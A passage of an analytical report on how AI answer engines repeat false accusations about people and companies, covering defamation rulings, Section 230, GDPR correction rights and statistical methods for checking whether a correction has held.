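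Most of the long correction times seem to be due to false claims that came back after a reported fix. Google said it had fixed the Wolf River answer, but the claim appeared under another query. It allegedly apologised to Keene, but the life-sentence claim was back about a year later. Meta's block covered written answers, but the voice feature repeated the claim. In each case the provider had apparently accepted that something was wrong and had acted, or said it had. The providers don't seem to have kept checking other wordings and products after the first clean answer. This pattern rests on three disputes and mostly on plaintiffs' accounts, but it is what we'd expect from the way the claims are stored.

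### Why lawsuits make correction look slower than it is

Someone who gets a quick correction has little reason to sue. The claim has reached fewer readers, the damages would be lower and a lawsuit would draw attention to the accusation. Brian Hood, the Australian mayor who never sued OpenAI, may have got the ChatGPT block within 40 days of the lawyers' letter, which would be faster than most of the cases above.

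An example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 complaints and corrects 950 in 5 days and the other 50 in 250 days. One person whose complaint was corrected in 5 days sues, as do ten who waited 250 days.

average over all complaints = (950 × 5 + 50 × 250) / 1,000 ≈ 17 days

average over the lawsuits = (1 × 5 + 10 × 250) / 11 ≈ 228 days

These numbers are invented, but the real imbalance could be even greater. PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation lawsuits in the United States over the two years to November 2025. OpenAI alone reported more than 76,000 correction requests, although many may have concerned account details. We can't tell from a handful of lawsuits what usually happens to a complaint.

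American law adds to the effect. Keene and Starbuck have to show that Google knew its statements were false or recklessly ignored the possibility, so their lawyers have a strong reason to collect false statements that appeared after each notice, while nobody has a similar reason to record the day a claim disappeared.

Disputes don't always reach court because a correction was slow. Wolf River apparently sued Google without complaining first, so its lawsuit wasn't a response to an ignored request. In other lawsuits, there is no correction time to measure. The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told one journalist, who didn't believe it, that a court document accused Walters of embezzlement.

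Few quick corrections are public, and those usually involve the press, as with the hot-dog championship and the liver tests. Both cases suggest that a provider can act within days when a national news organisation asks about an error, even if the fix is incomplete. Company X may not get the same treatment.

The public disputes probably exaggerate the typical delay, but not necessarily the longest delays. Lawsuits are expensive, so people who waited a year for a correction but couldn't afford to sue are missing from the record too.

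### The five disputes compared

For each claim, the table gives the number of days from notice to the last documented appearance. The two Starbuck rows for Google show that no single claim accounts for much of the 674 days.

| Dispute and claim | First sighting | Notice | Last documented appearance | Days from notice | Provider's account |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Munich publishers v. Google: fraud schemes | 20 January 2026 (accepted by the court) | 2 February 2026 (undisputed) | 10 February 2026 (alleged) | 8 | A machine-learning revision replaced the text |
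| Wolf River v. Google: attorney general's lawsuit | 2 September 2024 (alleged) | 12 March 2025 (press report) | 11 November 2025 (press report) | 244 | "Acted quickly to fix it" |
| Keene v. Google: life sentence | 24–30 May 2025 (alleged) | 27 May 2025 (alleged) | 15 June 2026 (alleged) | 384 | Private apology for an unknown error (alleged) |
| Starbuck v. Meta: Capitol riot | 5 August 2024 (alleged) | 5 August 2024 (alleged) | April 2025, by voice (alleged) | 239–267 | Was investigating in August 2024 |
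| Starbuck v. Google: link to Spencer | 13 December 2023 (alleged) | 13 December 2023 (alleged) | 22 February 2024, no dated example (alleged) | 71 | Addressed in 2023 |
| Starbuck v. Google: sexual misconduct | 14 August 2025 (alleged) | 31 July 2025 at the earliest, contents unknown (alleged) | 9 October 2025 (alleged) | Up to 70 | The lawsuit is mostly about Bard |

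## What must a provider do once it has been told?

None of the court rulings described below sets a fixed number of days for a provider to correct a false AI answer. In the United States, a warning sets no general deadline, but if the provider keeps publishing the claim afterwards, the plaintiff can use that as evidence of fault. A German court can order a provider to stop whether or not it was at fault. EU data-protection law entitles a person, but not a company, to a reply within a month.

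### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. According to Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a plaintiff in Delaware must show that the statement was defamatory, reached a third party, referred to the plaintiff, would be understood by the third party as defamatory, and caused injury. If a credit officer reads in an AI answer that a supplier has sued company X, and refuses company X a loan as a result, the officer is the third party and the lost loan is the injury. If only company X's lawyer has seen the answer, there is no case because the claim hasn't reached a third party.

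Notice matters because the plaintiff also has to show fault. American states generally require a private person or firm to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The plaintiff must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

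Judges developed these rules for publishers whose staff read a story before printing it. Nobody at Google reads an AI Overview before the user does, so at first there may be no employee who knew or suspected that it was false. Adams notes that a plaintiff has to trace actual malice to the people responsible for the publication, not just to the company. A complaint makes that easier, because once somebody at the provider has received the sentence and the reasons it is false, the provider can't easily argue that nobody knew.

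According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a blog founded by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, Starbuck's lawsuit might be able to show actual malice if Google's executives and lawyers knew about the false statements and the company kept publishing them. Courts have also inferred actual malice from a refusal to retract.

A provider can know about a complaint without knowing whether it is right, since people also complain about true claims. Company X's notice will therefore count for more in court if it quotes the answer and includes evidence, which is harder for the provider to ignore than a denial alone.

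### How OpenAI won against Mark Walters

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) describes the judge's three grounds as independent, so any one would have been enough.

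One ground for the ruling was that ChatGPT's answer didn't communicate a fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) gives the Georgia test as whether a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. The judge applied the test to a reader in Riehl's position. Riehl had seen ChatGPT's warnings, knew from experience that it made things up, and knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. He established in about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

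Another ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would invent things. Goldman (2025) reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the judge replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. The judge also found that Walters was a public figure, with 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment of the show, and that there was no actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in its efforts to prevent such errors, and Walters didn't challenge this.

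The last ground was damages. Walters admitted he had suffered no loss, and he couldn't claim punitive damages without first asking OpenAI for a retraction.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, emphasises that Walters couldn't show that OpenAI knew about the false output or recklessly disregarded the risk of it. AEI, an American think tank, argues that the outcome encourages AI companies to be open about their products' flaws. Goldman is more wary and points out that no lawsuit of this kind can succeed if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim. He also notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* treats the decision as limited to its unusual facts, but suggests that developers who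 warn users and work to reduce errors may not be liable for isolated ones.

The narrow reading seems right for someone like company X. A credit officer looking up a roofing firm has no special reason to doubt the answer, and a refused loan is a real loss. The judge also didn't have to decide what OpenAI should have done if Walters had asked for a retraction, because he hadn't. 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal by 15 November 2026.

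### What the 2026 rulings left open

On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's lawsuit against Google. Starbuck faced an easier test than the one Walters failed, because at this stage a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win.

Google argued, among other things, that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged actual malice. Adams said Starbuck might prove it by showing, for example, that the letters to Google's legal department identified the 22 disputed statements and reached the people responsible for policing the AI's output, who could have acted but didn't. Google objected that Starbuck hadn't explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams knew of no rule requiring a plaintiff to do that so early in a case. Adams also wasn't convinced that the legal department was the wrong place to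 complain.

This is of limited use to anyone deciding where to send a notice, because Starbuck still has to prove what was in the letters and who read them. If the letters described only some of the false accusations, a court may have to decide whether Google also knew about the rest.

Google relied on the Walters ruling, but Adams explained that it didn't settle the matter. The Georgia judge in that case had seen the evidence, which didn't show that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output was probably false, but Starbuck alleges that he told Google beforehand. Adams also declined to rule on Google's disclaimers because the record didn't show which warnings had appeared to which users.

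Some of Starbuck's other allegations are much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI admitted that it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that its makers had deliberately biased it against him. Adams wouldn't rule out either admission without evidence from Google. The Volokh Conspiracy's view that such admissions are red herrings is more persuasive, because Starbuck's whole case is that the AI makes things up.

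The ruling didn't decide whether Google was at fault or whether an AI answer can be defamatory. Google had accepted the second point only for the purposes of this motion.

Federal judge Thomas Durkin let part of Keene's lawsuit proceed in September 2026, Bot Mutiny reports. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, meaning a public figure only on certain subjects, so Keene has to prove actual malice. Google had argued, as Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026), that the disclaimers would stop ordinary users from taking an AI Overview as fact. Google also described the overviews as starting points for research. Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared, and he couldn't resolve that dispute at that stage.

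Keene's October amended complaint focuses on notice, alleging that Google failed to take reasonable steps for 17 months after the first complaint. Durkin ruled before Keene filed the amended complaint, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a complaint about a false claim of a life sentence also puts Google on notice of the later claim that Keene was a drug kingpin.

Wolf River's lawsuit has produced only a ruling about which court should hear it. A defendant can move some cases from state to federal court, but only within 30 days of learning that the case qualifies. *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) explains that the damages letter sent with Wolf River's complaint started the 30-day period. Google acted too late, and on 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota's state court. Large companies often prefer federal courts,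 partly because lawyers expect federal judges to dismiss more cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

Bryan didn't consider whether the overview defamed anyone, and by mid-November 報新聞 had found no state ruling on that question. Wolf River's case may still matter more to company X than the others do. Wolf River can point to cancelled contracts as evidence of its losses, which makes its case considerably stronger, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, the company may need to prove only negligence to recover those losses.

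### Does Section 230 protect an AI answer?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A company that hosts the blogger's false post about company X is therefore generally not liable for it, even after company X complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that notifying a host doesn't remove this immunity, and other courts have followed it.

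Section 230's protection doesn't extend to information that a service helped to create, even in part. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer conclude that the law doesn't protect AI-generated content. If it did, a warning would have little legal effect on the provider.

A provider's best counterargument is that its engine only passes on what other people have written. This argument is most plausible if an overview copied the blogger's sentence about the supplier word for word, as an ordinary search snippet does. It is much less plausible if the engine invented the lawsuit or confused the Leeds firm with the one in Ohio, because no outside page made that accusation. A summary in the engine's own words falls in between. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue that the answer depends heavily on how a system works.

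Oddly, this could mean that an engine is free to keep repeating a false claim after a complaint if it copied the claim from a web page, but not if it introduced the claim itself when summarising an accurate page.

In its motion in the Starbuck case, Google contested publication, actual malice and damages, but didn't claim immunity under Section 230. That suggests its lawyers didn't consider immunity their best defense for answers whose sources the AI had allegedly fabricated. Another provider could still claim it in a case about a sentence its AI had copied.

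### Retraction laws written for newspapers

Many American states have laws that encourage people to ask for a correction before suing. These laws come closest to setting a deadline for American publishers, although missing it usually affects the damages rather than being an offence in itself.

| State | Publishers covered | Time limits | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Newspapers and other publications | 7 days to correct after a written demand | A proper correction can rule out punitive damages |
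| California | Daily or weekly news publications and broadcasters | 20 days to demand a correction after learning of the statement, then 3 weeks to publish it | Without a demand, the plaintiff can recover only specific financial losses |
| Minnesota | Newspapers | 1 week to publish a retraction after notice | The plaintiff can recover general damages only if the newspaper doesn't retract |

It is often unclear whether retraction laws apply to an answer engine. Minnesota's law requires a newspaper to print the retraction in a regular issue under the heading "RETRACTION", in type of at least 18 points. ChatGPT doesn't publish issues, and the person who read the false answer may never ask about the subject again. A provider could perhaps comply by giving the right answer from then on, or by notifying the users who saw the wrong one if it still has their conversations.

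The Walters ruling suggests that at least Georgia's law can matter for a chatbot. Company X would be wise to send a written demand early, quote the false answer and keep proof of delivery, even if its lawyers aren't sure that the local law covers Google. The letter costs little and can also be evidence that the provider knew the answer was false.

### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Volokh proposed a duty he called notice-and-blocking. Under this duty, a provider that has been told its model is producing a particular false accusation must take reasonable steps to block that accusation, or risk liability if the model produces it again.

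A duty to act on reports of false claims would resemble the American system for copyright complaints, in which a website removes a file after the owner reports it. But an AI model has no single file to delete, because it writes each answer afresh and may repeat the claim in different words. Since filters let some paraphrases through, a fair duty would have to require reasonable effort rather than a perfect block.

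ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and nobody could check every sentence about every person before it appears. This is the providers' best argument, and notice-and-blocking accommodates it. A provider would have to act only on claims that someone had reported, which is a much smaller task.

But the duty does nothing for people who don't know about the claim. Three of Wolf River's customers allegedly cancelled contracts before Google received the lawsuit. The law professor Nina Brown argued in *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023) for treating chatbot defamation as a product-liability problem. A court would then ask whether the provider could have used a safer design, such as checking accusations of crime against a source before displaying them. This approach could protect Wolf River from the first day, although the court would have to judge complicated technical choices.

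A bigger worry about notice-and-blocking is that providers would block true statements to be safe. Suppose q is the probability that a complaint is justified, C is the cost to the provider of wrongly leaving the answer up, and B is the cost of blocking it. A provider that cares only about money will block the answer when

q × C > B

If C is $500,000 and q is 1%, leaving the answer up has an expected cost of $5,000. A sentence about a builder's fraud conviction is worth almost nothing to the provider, so the provider would block it even though the complaint is 99% likely to be wrong. These figures are invented, but the imbalance between the legal bill and the sentence's value to the provider is realistic.

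Copyright law reduces this problem by letting the person who posted a file contest its removal. There isn't an obvious person to object when an AI answer disappears. The newspaper that reported the builder's conviction probably won't find out that the answer is gone, and neither will the customers who would have wanted to know about the conviction.

Under the actual malice standard, a provider that investigates a complaint and honestly concludes that the answer is true has a good defence, so it doesn't have to block every answer that someone complains about. That protection is weaker when the complainant is a private figure who need only prove negligence. Requiring evidence with each notice, penalising forged documents and preferring temporary blocks would help limit wrongful blocking.

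### Why the Munich court held Google responsible

The Munich court went further than notice-and-blocking. It treated the AI Overviews about the two publishers as Google's own statements, so Google's responsibility didn't depend on a warning. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

German courts usually give search engines some protection because people need them to navigate the internet. According to PPC Land, the judges didn't extend this protection to AI Overviews because the feature wrote its own structured answer instead of listing links, and only Google controlled how it worked. None of the cited pages contained the connections the overview drew between the publishers and the other firms. The judges also reasoned that users could manage without overviews, because ordinary search results were still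 available.

The judges were concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the owners of the cited pages hadn't made the accusation. If Google were responsible only for obvious violations that someone had reported, the victim of a subtle falsehood might have no remedy. This argument is strong when the engine has invented or confused something, but weaker when it accurately repeats the blogger's post, because company X can still take action against the blogger.

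Google argued that the EU's Digital Services Act protected it because it was only hosting other people's information. The judges replied that Google's own system had generated the text, and that the Act allows courts to order even hosts to stop a violation. Alternatively, Google argued that it should have to act only after receiving notice of an obvious violation. This argument also failed, because a similar overview had appeared after the publishers complained.

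The AI label did not protect Google from liability either. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports Google's argument that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The Munich judges considered a "Titelseitenleser", the German legal term for someone who reads only the front page. Such a reader takes the overview as a complete answer and has no reason to check every claim. The Georgia judge, by contrast, considered a sceptical journalist who already suspected a mistake. This choice of reader explains much of the difference between the two rulings on disclaimers, and most people who look up a company are probably closer to the reader the Munich judges considered.

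The judges also held that AI statements don't have the free-speech protection of a person's opinions, because an algorithm produces the statements, according to ASIS International. In the American cases, by contrast, Google benefits from the actual malice rule, which the Supreme Court based on the constitutional protection of free speech.

A Frankfurt court had considered a similar question in September 2025, when plastic surgeons objected to Google's overview of a medical procedure. They relied on competition law rather than the right to protect one's reputation. PPC Land reports that the court refused an injunction because it found the overview wasn't false when read as a whole, but accepted that Google could in principle be liable for incorrect overviews.

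The two decisions are compatible, since only the Munich judges found that the overview was false. But they could lead to different results for company X. Suppose an overview opens with "Yes, a supplier has sued company X" and mentions in its last line that a court dismissed the case. A court might find the overview accurate if it considers the whole answer, but not if it considers how someone who reads only the opening would understand it.

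The Munich order is an interim injunction, and no higher court had confirmed it when PPC Land reported on it. It wasn't yet final in June 2026, when Google said it would appeal. A higher court could still reject the idea that an overview is Google's own statement, so other providers can't assume the law is settled.

### Does an order against one sentence cover a paraphrase?

A court can fine Google up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. It can also impose up to six months in custody on Google's managers, with a limit of two years in total. Any fine would go to the state rather than to the publishers.

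Under the German "Kerntheorie", or core theory, an injunction also covers later statements that differ in wording but keep the same core. This matters for AI answer engines because they rephrase their answers, so an order that covered only exact wording would be nearly useless. The Munich order bans the claim that the publishers lure customers into paid subscriptions without their knowledge. An overview saying that customers "end up paying for magazines they never ordered" would probably violate it. A claim that the publishers were slow to answer emails might also be harmful, but the order would have to list it separately.

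The EU's highest court took a similar approach in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician. It held that a national court can order a host to remove equivalent posts whose message is essentially unchanged. The order has to identify the person and the statement clearly enough that the host doesn't need to make its own legal assessment, partly so that it can use automated tools. A provider that a court regards as the speaker, rather than as a host of other people's posts like Facebook, may well have to do more.

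A German court can impose a fine only if the company was at fault, but negligence is enough. If Google installed a well-tested filter for the banned claims and one strangely worded answer got through, it could argue that it had done everything reasonable. That argument would be much harder to make if the publishers had already reported that wording, or if Google had tested the filter only on the original search. A dispute about a paraphrase could therefore become a dispute about how well the provider tested its filter.

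The core theory also offers a way to tell a repeated claim from a new one, which was difficult with the alleged answers about Keene and guns. A lawyer requesting an order should describe the accusation broadly enough to cover rewordings, but not so broadly that a judge finds it vague.

### What data-protection law requires within a month

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a person can ask for a correction without proving damage to reputation, negligence or actual malice. John Smith, the teacher whom an engine confuses with a convicted builder, could ask for one even if nobody has believed the claim.

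The accuracy principle in Article 5 requires an organisation to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Whether data counts as inaccurate depends on why the organisation is using it. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected "without undue delay". It also lets them have incomplete data completed, which might help someone who was acquitted if the engine mentions the court case but not the acquittal.

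Under Article 12, the organisation must tell the person what it has done without undue delay, and at the latest within one month of receiving the request. It can take two more months if the request is complex or it has many requests, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person about the right to complain to a regulator or go to court, all within one month.

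If John Smith writes to a provider on 10 March, the provider must therefore reply by 10 April, or by 10 June if it properly extends the deadline. If it did nothing in the meantime and people saw 10 false answers a day, as in the blocking example, they would see about 310 by the April deadline or 920 by the June one.

For a faster response, someone who disputes the accuracy of data can use Article 18 to require the organisation to restrict use of that data while it checks. For an answer engine, this could mean temporarily blocking the disputed claim. This seems to suit a provider that can block an answer in hours but may need weeks to establish who is right, although it is less clear how the provider would restrict one fact inside a model's weights.

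A provider might reply within a month without having corrected the claim. For example, it might truthfully report that it has removed a page from retrieval while the model's answers still contain the claim. But the accuracy principle still applies after the reply, so John Smith could complain again if the claim returns.

### noyb's complaints against OpenAI

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rights against ChatGPT. Its April 2024 complaint concerned the date of birth of its founder, Max Schrems, which OpenAI had said it couldn't correct. According to noyb, OpenAI offered to block data on prompts such as his name, but couldn't do so without blocking all information about him.

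The weaknesses of knowledge editing show that OpenAI's difficulty was real. But the GDPR has no general exception for systems that are hard to correct, and noyb argued that a company that can't make its system comply shouldn't use it to generate information about people. Taken literally, that could prevent a language model from answering almost any question about a living person, including the many it would answer correctly.

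A middle position is to ask what the provider could reasonably have done. Giving the model a stored correction before it answers wouldn't change its weights, but it could let ChatGPT state the right date without blocking Schrems's name. It isn't clear whether a regulator would accept this as rectification. The person concerned probably cares most about the answer other people see.

noyb brought the second complaint to Norway's data-protection authority in March 2025, for Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had told him that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. It mixed this with true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. The true details made it clear which Holmen the answer was about, and they would also have made the invention more believable to a neighbour.

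ChatGPT had stopped making the claim by then, but noyb still asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust its model. The dispute is about whether the provider only has to change what people see or also has to remove whatever produced the claim. Noyb's concern is reasonable, because a claim can easily return in different wording or in another product. But if the model invented the murders, there may be no stored sentence to delete.

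In May 2024, a task force of European data-protection authorities said in a report on ChatGPT that OpenAI's warnings help users avoid misunderstanding the output, but aren't enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. It reasoned that users are likely to take ChatGPT's answers about people as accurate. The Munich judges later reached a similar decision about Google's label.

Regulators have moved more slowly than providers are required to. Austria's authority passed the Schrems complaint to Ireland's because OpenAI runs its European service from Dublin. The Irish authority was still handling it when noyb filed the Holmen complaint, 325 days after the first one. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision on whether blocking counts as a correction. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, which OpenAI contested. That decision mainly concerned transparency,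 age checks and the legal basis for training, so it doesn't settle the question either.

Company X can't use any of these rights, because the GDPR protects living people, not companies. It has to rely on defamation law or similar rules to challenge, for example, a false claim that a supplier has sued it. If the false claim is that its director committed fraud, the director can make a GDPR request in their own name, and a successful one could remove the most damaging part of the answer.

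## How can an outsider verify that a correction has held?

Outsiders can't inspect an engine's index, saved copies or weights, so they have to judge by its answers. Those answers vary too much for one correct reply to show that a correction has held. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions, each 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. Two answers to the same question named different first items 32% of the time. The questions called for lists of things such as board games, but a false claim about a company could likewise appear in some answers and not in others.

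### How many clean answers are enough?

Suppose the false lawsuit appears in a share p of an engine's answers about company X. If the checks are independent, the chance that n of them all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of answers with the claim | Chance that 20 checks all miss it | Checks needed to bring the chance of missing it below 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
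| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Marketers who track brands in AI answers use far fewer checks. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) warns them against relying on a single observation, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues put the recommended number at seven or eight. That may be enough to track a popular brand, but it is too few to rule out a rare accusation, because eight checks have about a two-thirds chance of missing a claim that appears in 5% of answers.

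If all n checks are clean, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit for p, with 95% confidence:

p < 3/n

The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so np is about 3. Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns that finding no cases doesn't prove a treatment is harmless.

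After 300 answers without the false claim, the chance that any given answer repeats it is probably below 1%. For John Smith, the teacher who appeared in 100 answers a day in the blocking example, that could still mean one false answer a day.

A clean result means more if the tester asked the same questions before the fix. If 40 out of 100 answers mentioned the lawsuit then and none do now, something has clearly changed. But if the claim appeared in only 1% of answers, there is a 37% chance that 100 checks would all come back clean even without a correction.

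### Why repeated checks may not be independent

If the engine returns the same cached answer 20 times, the tester has made only one check. Newly written answers can also draw on the same stored copy of a web page, and the tester doesn't know how old that copy is. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, note that a provider may also send different accounts or sessions to different versions of a model without saying so. Checks from one account might then all test a version that most customers don't get.

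Replayed answers may not be a large problem, since Busch-Geertsema and colleagues rarely got exactly the same answer twice. The choice of question matters more. Differences between questions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how stable the answers were, while topic, engine and country together accounted for less than 5%. A tester could ask about lawsuits against Wolf River 300 times and never see the false claim, even if a search with the word "complaint" still produced it.

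Survey researchers adjust for this kind of overlap with a formula that also gives a rough guide here:

effective checks = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of times the tester asks each wording, and r, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much more alike answers to the same wording are than answers to different wordings. Suppose r is 0.3, an invented figure. If the tester asks 10 wordings 30 times each, the 300 checks are equivalent to only about 31 independent ones, and the upper limit for p rises from 1% to about 10%. If the tester asks 100 wordings three times each, the checks are equivalent to about 188 independent ones, and the limit is 1.6%. For the same number of checks, it is therefore better to use more wordings and repeat each one less.

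### A test set for one false claim

A good test set covers the ways customers might come across the claim, including requests that don't mention a lawsuit.

| Type | Example for company X |
|---|---|
| Neutral question | "Has company X in Leeds ever been sued?" |
| Open request | "Write a short profile of company X." |
| Leading question | "Why did a supplier sue company X?" |
| Task that presupposes the claim | "Summarise the supplier's lawsuit against company X in 50 words, with no disclaimers." |
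| Decision | "Should we give company X 60 days to pay?" |
| Control | "What does company X make?" |

The controls show whether the provider has corrected the claim or just blocked the company's name.

Open-ended requests matter because a model can repeat a false story even when the prompt doesn't mention it. For *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Of the model's 36 answers, 15 contained claims of arson arrests, and 13 of those 15 were responses to prompts that never mentioned arson.

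Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a tester who searched for that number would have missed the other eight. Someone checking on company X should likewise look for any statement that implies a lawsuit, not just the original sentence.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a correction carries over to decisions. They taught a small model false capital cities and then retrained it on the right ones. The retrained model preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but in a game that depended on the same facts it chose the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Most of the wrong choices weren't the old false capitals, so the training had done wider damage. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the model recovered most of its ability. These were laboratory models, but a provider that corrects a claim by changing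 a model's weights should test whether the model's advice reflects the correction, as well as whether it states the fact correctly.

An outsider can use leading questions to test whether an engine accepts a false assumption. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) is a useful model. It tested assistants on 100 fact-checked claims, with questions written from the viewpoints of a "Fact-Checker" and a "Claim Believer". In *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that two small models' accuracy fell by 30 to 60 percentage points when the questions contained factual errors.

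### When a task hides the correction

A model may correct a false claim when asked about it directly, but accept the same claim when it appears in a task. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims, first presenting each claim alone and then including it in up to 10 ordinary tasks, with instructions such as "limited to around 50 words" or "no disclaimers needed".

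| Model | Corrected the claim when it stood alone | Share of those claims it accepted in at least one task |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that Tesla didn't launch the Model S in 2008, but when asked to write part of a literature review, it described the car as having debuted that year.

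The last column overstates the risk of a single request, because one failure in up to 10 attempts was enough to count. In a separate test that combined all the task instructions, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30% of the claims, Gemini 58.3% and Claude 4%. The researchers used developer interfaces between January and March 2026, and newer models may do better. But most of the claims contradicted well-known facts. A model with no information about company X can't correct a claim about it unless it searches or the provider supplies the correction.

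In these tasks the user introduces the claim, so the tester should count failures separately from answers that bring up the lawsuit when the user hasn't mentioned it. Both could mislead a credit officer, but only the second clearly counts as a recurrence.

### Wordings, products and accounts

Even trivial edits to a search can change which sources an AI answer engine uses. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 Google searches, with edits such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the AI Overviews' source lists was 0.69 for two identical searches, 0.49 for the original and edited searches, and 0.53 for searches from a phone and a desktop computer.

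The test set should also include every language company X's customers use, since ChatGPT gave the right German VAT rate only in German. Country matters less than language on average, but Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a marked difference between Germany and the United States on at least one engine for about one question in six.

Each product needs its own test because products can give different answers to the same question. When asked for folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never mentioned it. Different features on the same results page can also disagree. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared the AI overviews and quoted extracts that Google showed for the same 322 searches about pregnancy and baby care. The overviews and extracts gave different numbers in 18.7% of cases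 and directly contradicted each other in 1.8%.

Testing through a developer interface is cheaper, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT's ordinary users see. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) compared the app's answers with the developer interface's answers to the same shopping questions. The two answers had no source website in common in 60.9% of ChatGPT pairs and 43.4% of Gemini pairs. Automated testing looks more reliable for AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues found that a commercial service for collecting search results matched a signed-in browser about as closely as two of its own runs matched each other.

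A tester's own account may give unusual answers. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user, and found that ChatGPT had made 95% of them without a direct command. After a week of questions from company X's lawyer, ChatGPT might have saved a note that the lawyer disputes the lawsuit, and might tailor its answers to that. A fresh account avoids this problem but may not show what customers see, since their accounts have memories too. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), participants pasted 13 set questions into their own logged-in ChatGPT accounts, and company X could ask a few willing customers to do the same.

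### Repeating the test over weeks

The pages an answer engine cites change even when nobody has corrected anything. Chen and Koudas split 90 days of answers about home internet into two-week periods. Some pages of a website were cited more than others, and they measured how much of that variation two periods shared. Within a single period, 63% to 67% of the variation was repeatable.

| Engine | Still shared two weeks later | Still shared ten weeks later |
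|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini | 47% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 22% | 0% |

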